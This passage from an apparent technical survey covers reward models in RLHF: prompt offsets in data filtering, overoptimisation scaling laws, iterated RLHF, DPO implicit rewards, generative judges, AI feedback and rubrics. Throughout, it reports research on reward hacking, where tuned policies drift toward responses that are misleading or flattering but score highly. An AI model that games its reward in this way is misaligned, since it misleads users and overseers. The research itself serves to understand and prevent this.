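The first part measures errors in the differences in reward between responses. The second is the squared difference between the prompt's average reward and its average human rating, and it ties the prompt's zero point to human judgement. Bradley–Terry training has no equivalent of the second part.

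The zero points need not be arbitrary. A reward model applies the same weights to every prompt, so if it has learned to reward accuracy, it will probably give higher average scores to prompts with more accurate responses. The zero points can therefore contain useful information, even though the loss does not require it.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, and kept the top 30%. Human annotators had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selecting responses at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting them by the human ratings would give 3.73. The sets selected by six reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

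For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then averaged the scores of 12 other responses, written by two small language models, and subtracted that average from the prompt's scores. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell most for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the leading reward model on RMGAP. The subtraction replaced half of that model's selection with responses rated 0.66 points lower on average, which removed about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

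The useful part of the offset depended on the prompt, not just on how good the responses looked in isolation. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation across prompts between the reward models' average scores and the average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

Other data show that these zero points can be unreliable. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34–64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46–60% in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect real differences in quality, since the responses came from different sources.

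### Training on each prompt's average rating

To improve the zero points directly, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways. The first version learned the rating gaps between responses and each prompt's average rating. The second learned the same gaps but was given averages from other prompts. The third learned only the gaps. They trained each version with five random seeds at two model sizes and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

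At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version trained only on gaps, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the version with shuffled averages. However, the version trained only on gaps had the best pairwise accuracy, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the version with correct averages. The smaller models showed the same pattern. A developer who chose a reward model for data filtering by pairwise accuracy would therefore have chosen the version trained only on gaps, even though it selected lower-rated responses.

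This improvement requires ratings, because comparisons within prompts cannot supply the missing averages. Policy tuning does not need it, because an offset adds a term to the policy's update that averages to zero. The term makes training noisier but does not change its direction on average. GRPO removes this noise by subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt, which helps tuning even though the same subtraction harms data filtering.

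Selecting higher-rated responses may not produce a better model either. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data selected with and without subtracting the averages and detected no difference. Selecting by unadjusted scores also favours prompts that already have good responses. With the averages subtracted, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated responses, where a model may most need practice.

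## Transfer to the tuned model's own responses

Even on familiar prompts, tuning shifts the model's responses, and the reward model overrates many of the new ones. How far developers can safely tune the model depends on how many comparisons they have and which model wrote the compared responses.

### How tuning leaves the data behind

The problem builds up in a loop:

1. Annotators compare responses from the reference model, and the reward model learns scores that are roughly right for typical ones.
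2. Tuning raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including some that the reward model overrates.
3. The policy now often writes kinds of response that were rare in the comparisons, so few labels exist that could correct their scores.
4. Further tuning against the same scores makes the most overrated responses more common still.

Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are ordinary, 9% are good and 1% are impressive but misleading. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The exact solution for the tuned policy then gives these results:

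| β | Share of misleading responses | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 83.7% | 1.81 | −0.70 |

Light tuning helps because good responses are initially more common than misleading ones. With stronger tuning, the misleading responses' higher scores outweigh their rarity. About 2% of pairs from the reference model contain a misleading response, compared with 97% of pairs from the policy tuned with β = 0.25.

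*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It proposes letting the reward model adapt during tuning, using the policy's internal representations as an additional input.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the reference model's responses generally don't produce the best reward model for the tuned policy's responses. When a reward model can't match people's preferences everywhere, training favours accuracy on the responses the reference model produces often. If the reward model could match those preferences exactly, unlimited labels would be enough, because the reference model gives every response some probability.

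### The shape of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this process in the gold-reward experiment described at the start. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold reward R closely followed these curves:

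best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a describes the initial improvement and b describes the damage from further optimisation. Each method has its own values of a and b. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. According to their formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

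Policies could be optimised further against larger reward models before gold reward began to fall. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed almost constant as the reward model grew, while b fell smoothly, so larger reward models helped mostly by reducing the loss of gold reward at high KL. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from tuning than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

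More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold reward than training for one, but a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a much higher gold reward.

Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier. Runs with different penalties had about the same gold reward at the same KL, but those with a penalty had a higher proxy reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

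Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response whose proxy reward is 2 points above average then has an expected gold reward 1 point above average. Such noise makes the expected gain in gold reward half the gain in proxy reward at every level of optimisation, but never turns it into a loss. The fall must therefore come from noise with a different distribution or from another kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

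The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

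Under best-of-n, the average true reward can fall and then rise again as n grows, so a developer who stops increasing n at the first fall may miss a higher reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that the average has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in the top 0.1% by proxy score, 0 for the rest of the top 1%, 1 for the rest of the top 10%, and 0 for everything else. The average true reward is then 0.73 at n = 25, 0.30 at n = 250 and 0.95 at n = 3,000.

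For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This condition is plausible for a reward model that is reliable up to some score and misleading above it.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence allowed during tuning.

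In their model, every possible response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so a larger p makes a comparison useful for more prompts. Developers choose the pairs to compare without knowing any rewards. The gain over a base policy that ignores rewards is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

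The proof derives a separate limit from each quantity:

- **The KL budget.** By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).
- **The comparisons.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. The best of N independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With N = 1 + 2pM, where the 1 allows for settling for an average response, this gives the second limit.

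Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which reveals the complete ranking if the labels have no noise. The policy then draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the best. Comparing every pair covers far fewer than 2M responses, but log √M is half of log M, so for large M the gain is smaller by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough responses.

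### Testing the law

In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues took the gold reward from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and used its labels to train proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all built on Qwen3 base models. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The reference model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote all the training and test responses.

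For each proxy, the researchers found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward. They then fitted a straight line to the peak gains at ten values of M, using each of four functions of M in turn. They repeated this with tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses according to their proxy scores, using the exact solution for the tuned policy. In the noisy runs, they drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each function explains, for four of the ten settings.

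| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less well between √log M and log M, which have similar shapes over this range. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the difference in fit was not significant in any setting, and log M fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better for both larger proxies.

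The choice between √log M and log M matters more for extrapolation. If the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, going from 300,000 to 300 million adds 85% of the gain between those first two points under √log M and 111% under log M.

Either way, returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling work by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling √log M requires raising M to its fourth power, which would take 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

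The theory doesn't fully explain the experiment. It treats rewards as independent, so labels give no information about responses that nobody compared. Yet the proxies improved the choice among new responses to new prompts, which required learning patterns that generalise. The parameter p allows one comparison to help with several prompts, but only when the same response suits them all. The law was therefore observed to hold on new text, but the theory doesn't derive it for that case.

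The theory also predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each reward given the labels, so optimising it further never lowers the expected true reward. Real proxies make systematic errors, and the formula doesn't describe how much damage those errors cause once tuning goes past the peak.

The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy. Every response came from the reference model, so the proxies were never tested on the new kinds of text that reinforcement learning can produce. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using gold rewards, which developers don't have, so an ordinary project could stop too early or too late and gain less.

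### Fresh comparisons and iterated RLHF

Developers can collect new comparisons on the tuned policy's responses, retrain the reward model and tune the policy again, a cycle called iterated RLHF. In the reward-shift bound of Tang and colleagues, labelling responses closer to the policy's own reduces the coverage coefficient, but the analysis doesn't include a rule for how many labels to collect.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold reward is higher than after a single round by

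b · d · log k

Two rounds would add 0.69bd and four would add 1.39bd, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also fail for large k, because the formula doesn't hold for very short distances.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested the idea over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters and the policy had 410 million. Each round added preferences on responses to 1,000 instructions, and most configurations used eight random seeds.

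The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence from the reference model exceeded about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the reference model, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL by the fourth round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

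Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons clearly outperformed the first reward model, which had the same amount of data. Labels on a tuned policy's responses were therefore more useful than the same number on the reference model's responses.

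Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds worked about as well as using the latest model alone, and was not a substitute for pooling the comparison data. Averaging the scores did come close to pooling with 160-million-parameter proxies, but it required running several reward models during tuning.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy from the reference model in each round was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous policy, overoptimisation carried over, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because the policy's responses had become less varied. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the model it had started from led to steady improvement on average, but did not recover the most overoptimised runs.

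Wolf and colleagues also relate the cycle to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they predict. A reward model is stable if tuning a policy on it and then retraining it on that policy's responses gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. RLHF often violates this condition because tuning with a small β magnifies small differences in reward.

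Fresh comparisons help because they cover responses like the policy's own, and higher-quality responses from another model are not a substitute. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of responses from the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both datasets and judged the tuned policies. The policy's win rate was 26.8% with the Qwen pairs and 22.4% with the Gemini pairs. Combining the datasets raised it to 30.7% but brought no improvement on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, so the extra wins may reflect features that GPT-4.1 favours.

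### Updating the reward model continuously

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) shortened each round to a single batch of 64 comparisons. After each batch, they updated both the reward model and a policy built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotators' choices.

The full method, with fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 choices between the starting policy's responses. It also beat a periodic version that collected 25,600 choices at a time and then retrained both models from the beginning. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million choices with the full method would match a billion with ordinary RLHF.

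Such ratios can make a modest improvement look very large. If the gain grows as √log M, raising it 10% above its level at 20,000 comparisons would take about 160,000 comparisons in total. A method that achieves a 10% larger gain with the same 20,000 comparisons would then appear eight times as efficient.

The saving depended on the choice of pairs as well as on fresh responses. For each prompt, the method generated 16 responses and asked for a preference between the two on which 100 small reward predictors disagreed most. In a sentiment classification task, for example, "positive" and "Neutral" were an informative pair, whereas "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" were not.

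Continuous updating alone does not prevent collapse. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or training more slowly, gave worse results.

### Reusing old comparisons

Because new labels are expensive, Ackermann and colleagues tried to adapt the old ones. They gave each comparison a weight of

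w = [π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π_ref(y_w | x) · π_ref(y_l | x)]

so that pairs the current policy is likely to write count for more. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the reward model with new weights and moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds of this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, according to a gold reward model.

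Reweighting probably contributed only a small part of the method's improvement. Exact weights vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. As a result, a pair that the current policy is e⁵⁰ times less likely to write than the reference model keeps about 95% of its weight. In a test with one random seed, ordinary tuning won 59.6% of comparisons, moving only the KL reference point raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from moving the reference point, without any change to the reward model.

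Another way to avoid new human labels is to have existing models label the current policy's responses. *AERO* (2026) does this for pairs on which its reward models agree and sends the rest to an outside labeller. It trains the policy on the reward models' labels but never retrains the reward models on them, since that would reinforce their mistakes. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a method that retrained the reward model on synthetic labels had a lower win rate than ordinary tuning in three of four settings.

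### Deciding when to stop

Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a tuning run after a set number of consecutive falls in an outside evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. Waiting for several falls guards against random variation, but the method still depends on the quality of the evaluation. If the evaluation shares the reward model's biases, its score can keep rising while the true reward falls.

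For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method estimates the best n from a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. Expert ratings or a stronger model could supply the true rewards, which developers need only once. The same calibration works for soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. In a simulation where the proxy reward was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, calibrated soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

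Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the KL budget K from the number of comparisons M, with K growing as log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify 2.3 more nats. Under best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, this means increasing n in proportion to M. Developers still have to find the starting budget by experiment, because p has no direct equivalent in a real dataset.

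The rule is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, which uses KL less efficiently. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, the reward model had learned from preferences on 1,000 instructions. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, but gold reward fell severely only after about 200 nats of KL.

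## Pipelines that carry the reward by another route

Most of the experiments so far used a reward model that reads a response and outputs a number. Developers can instead leave the reward implicit in the policy, have a language model reason before writing a verdict, or write down what they want and have another AI check responses against it. These methods can generalise differently even when they start from the same comparisons.

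### A reward inside the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reuses a step from the earlier proof of the exact solution for the tuned policy, which expresses the reward as

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is a prompt offset, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the policy in place of π_opt and fit it to the comparisons directly:

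loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). In the earlier two-response example with β = 1, tuning raised B from 20% to about 40% and lowered A from 80% to about 60%. The implicit rewards are about 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A, which matches the original gap of 1 point.

In theory, this route loses nothing. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function's scores for each prompt x gives an adjusted reward. The reference model's probabilities, multiplied by exp(adjusted reward/β), then sum to one, so they form a possible policy whose implicit reward is the adjusted reward. Every reward function thus has an implicit version that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. With unlimited comparisons covering all responses, sufficiently flexible models and exact tuning, DPO and RLHF would produce the same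 policy.

That argument shows what an implicit reward can represent, but not which of the many rewards that fit a limited dataset will result from training. DPO also leaves out the stage that trains the policy on unlabelled prompts, so in its basic form it learns only from the labelled prompts and responses.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with separate reward models built from the same language models. They trained both on each of three preference datasets and tested them on five other datasets. On held-out data from the training source, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The table shows the results after training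 on HH-RLHF.

| Starting model | Familiar data: implicit | Familiar data: separate | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

These tests changed prompts and responses together. Lin and colleagues isolated prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. They isolated response shift by keeping the UltraFeedback prompts and having two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses. The implicit reward was less accurate under both shifts.

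The difference also affected tuned policies. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, labelling its new responses with either the separate reward model or the implicit reward. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

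In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues trace the gap to how each reward changes during training. A separate reward model generalises through its internal representations, so a paraphrase of a preferred response usually gains reward too. An implicit reward also depends on the individual tokens. The probabilities of all next tokens must add up to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers that of others that could take its place, including synonyms.

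Suppose training raises the probability that an answer begins with "Certainly" from 30% to 60%. The combined probability of all other openings then falls from 70% to 40%. If each falls by the same factor, an answer that begins with "Sure" loses β ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.56β of implicit reward, even though "Sure" means the same thing as "Certainly".

The researchers tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit rewards fell to about 2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, because training had pushed the rewards for paraphrases in the wrong direction.

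Razin and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because its model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes can be very hard to find, even though they are easy to check. The model with the implicit reward never generated a correct route, yet it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the separate reward model.

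On ordinary preference data, the result depended on the kind of shift. The figures below are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Chat with paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
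| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does clearly better in the third row, and Razin and colleagues don't establish why. This result also conflicts with one from Lin and colleagues, whose separate reward model, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning comparisons against 71.7% for the implicit reward. The two studies used different starting models and partly different tests. The evidence that the implicit reward is weaker with new wording is therefore stronger than the evidence for any general ranking of the two routes.

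### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

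For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), also fitted these win rates. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the match is weak evidence that the underlying process is the same.

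The cause may differ because the DPO loss constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one preference for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. This is true of a policy that gives A and B 50% each, but also of one that gives them 0.1% each and gives C, which nobody judged, 99.8%. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses during tuning, which would discourage such a large shift towards C unless the reward model favoured it.

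The same freedom lets the preferred response become less likely during training. If its probability halves while the rejected response's falls to a tenth, the gap in implicit reward still grows by β ln 5. In small simulations by Rafailov and colleagues, both labelled responses became less likely and unlabelled ones became more likely. The summaries at first improved while the probability fell, so the fall was not harmful in itself.

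### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict or score. While writing the assessment, it can solve a mathematics problem or trace a program line by line, using abilities that its base model has but that the preference comparisons did not teach. Its instructions can also describe what to reward.

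In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to judge two responses on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, and to ignore their order and length. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the response labelled as better and −1 for choosing the other. They gave it no examples of good reasoning, so training strengthened any reasoning that led to the right verdict, even when that reasoning was faulty.

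Guo and colleagues convert verdicts on pairs of responses into Elo ratings, which serve as rewards for tuning. Calculating these ratings can require comparing every pair. When they need only the best response, they run a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons for 32 responses instead of 496.

They also trained a model, DirectJudge, from the same base models and on the same data, but without the written reasoning. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with an ordinary reward model for reference.

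| Model | Difficult chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 7B | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| With reasoning, 7B | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| DirectJudge, 32B | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| With reasoning, 32B | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (outputs a score only) | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% | 94.3% |

Reasoning helped most on tasks where a judge can work out the answer. It lowered accuracy on safety for the smaller model and on difficult chat for the larger one, perhaps because those judgements depend more on learned norms than on step-by-step deduction.

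The Skywork model led on RewardBench, but when picking the best of 32 answers to knowledge, mathematics and science questions, it chose correctly only 55.8% of the time, against 77.4% for the 32B reasoning model. The 32B model's training data included pairs whose answers had been checked by a program. The 7B version trained without these pairs and still reached 66.8%, so the checked labels can't explain the whole advantage. Both reasoning models started from models that already solved problems through long written reasoning, which probably helped.

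Generative reward models also seem to avoid the wording problem of implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues repeated their tests by asking a model whether a response is good and taking the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about separate reward models also held for this kind of model.

### Combining specialists

Training one generative reward model on several subjects can weaken what it learned about each. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on judgements of mathematics, then repeated the training with code and safety added. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

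| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Every addition reduced accuracy in mathematics. Su and colleagues attribute this to updates for one subject undoing updates for another. The training signal also depends only on the final verdict, so it doesn't show which part of a judgement was wrong.

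Their alternative trains a specialist for each subject and then combines the specialists in one student model. The student writes a judgement, and the specialist for that subject assigns a probability to each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, so the student gets feedback on the whole judgement.

The student averaged 79.5% accuracy over 12 test sets, slightly above the specialists' 79.1%. This required a correction for length, because mathematics judgements contained 63% of all tokens. Without extra weight for the other subjects, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety.

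Besides its gain in chat, the combined model did better than mixed training by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but worse at comparing two pieces (65.0% against 67.7%). Judging mathematics, code and safety well therefore gave no reliable advantage in judging creative writing.

### Feedback from another AI

Developers often replace annotators with a language model that labels comparisons. A label uses only a little of the information that such a model could supply. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, use a large "teacher" model in three further ways to train a small reward model:

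- **Scores.** The teacher scores both responses, and the reward model learns to match the gap between the scores. This supplies the strength of preference that a label leaves out.
- **Edits.** The teacher improves the rejected response with as few changes as possible. The two versions then have similar length and style, which leaves fewer shortcuts to learn.
- **Example answers.** The reward model also trains to predict the teacher's own answers, so that it keeps its general knowledge of language.

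With GPT-4o as the teacher and 10,000 prompts, training on labels alone gave 70.3% accuracy on RewardBench. Adding scores raised it to 72.7%, edits to 76.8% and example answers to 79.5%. On EvalBiasBench, which tests for known biases in judges, the full method raised accuracy from 30.0% to 57.5%. Pukdee and colleagues had warned that edited pairs may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, but this method fits score gaps directly instead.

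When the prompts came with high-quality preference labels, Zhou and colleagues' method scored higher than ordinary training on average, but lower on difficult chat (64.3% against 71.3%).

The method also adapted to a new domain with little data. With 10,000 Arabic prompts, it produced a reward model that ranked 85.4% of Arabic comparisons correctly. Ordinary training on the same number of samples reached 72.2%, and a larger general-purpose reward model trained on 40 million samples reached 81.3%. A small amount of targeted AI feedback can therefore work better than transfer from a very large general dataset.

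AI feedback removes some of the randomness in human labels but adds the teacher model's biases, such as the bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in commercial language models. If a teacher chose the more flattering answer 80% of the time and the reward model could detect only flattery, tuning with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a flattering answer by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

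### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into written criteria. A language model judges whether a response meets each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. Part of the reward information therefore comes from a stated principle. For example, a rubric can weight avoiding dangerous medical advice ten times as heavily as correct spelling. Whitfill and Slocum showed that ordinary preference labels do not record this difference. A rubric's criteria also apply to prompts for which nobody has collected comparisons.

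The judge still has to recognise whether an unfamiliar response meets a criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this strong dependence on the judge as a drawback that comes with extending reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks. If the judge wrongly passes convincing falsehoods, tuning makes them more common, just as tuning on a learned reward amplifies that reward's errors. Anything the rubric leaves out earns no reward, and a criterion such as thoroughness can encourage longer answers.

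Rubrics can also contain information from comparisons. *IterSynth* (2026), which describes a system for long web searches, used Claude to derive rubrics from 20 pairs of successful and unsuccessful runs. For each pair, Claude listed criteria that separated the better run from the worse one, then merged the lists into at most five criteria for each part of the system. If the successful runs shared an irrelevant habit, the rubric could turn that habit into a rule. A developer can read and delete such a rule much more easily than they can find and remove a bias in a reward model's weights.

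A model can also absorb written criteria during training. In *RM-OPD*, Su and colleagues showed the specialists a list of criteria for each subject but did not show it to the student. This raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points, but its judgements also grew from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning.

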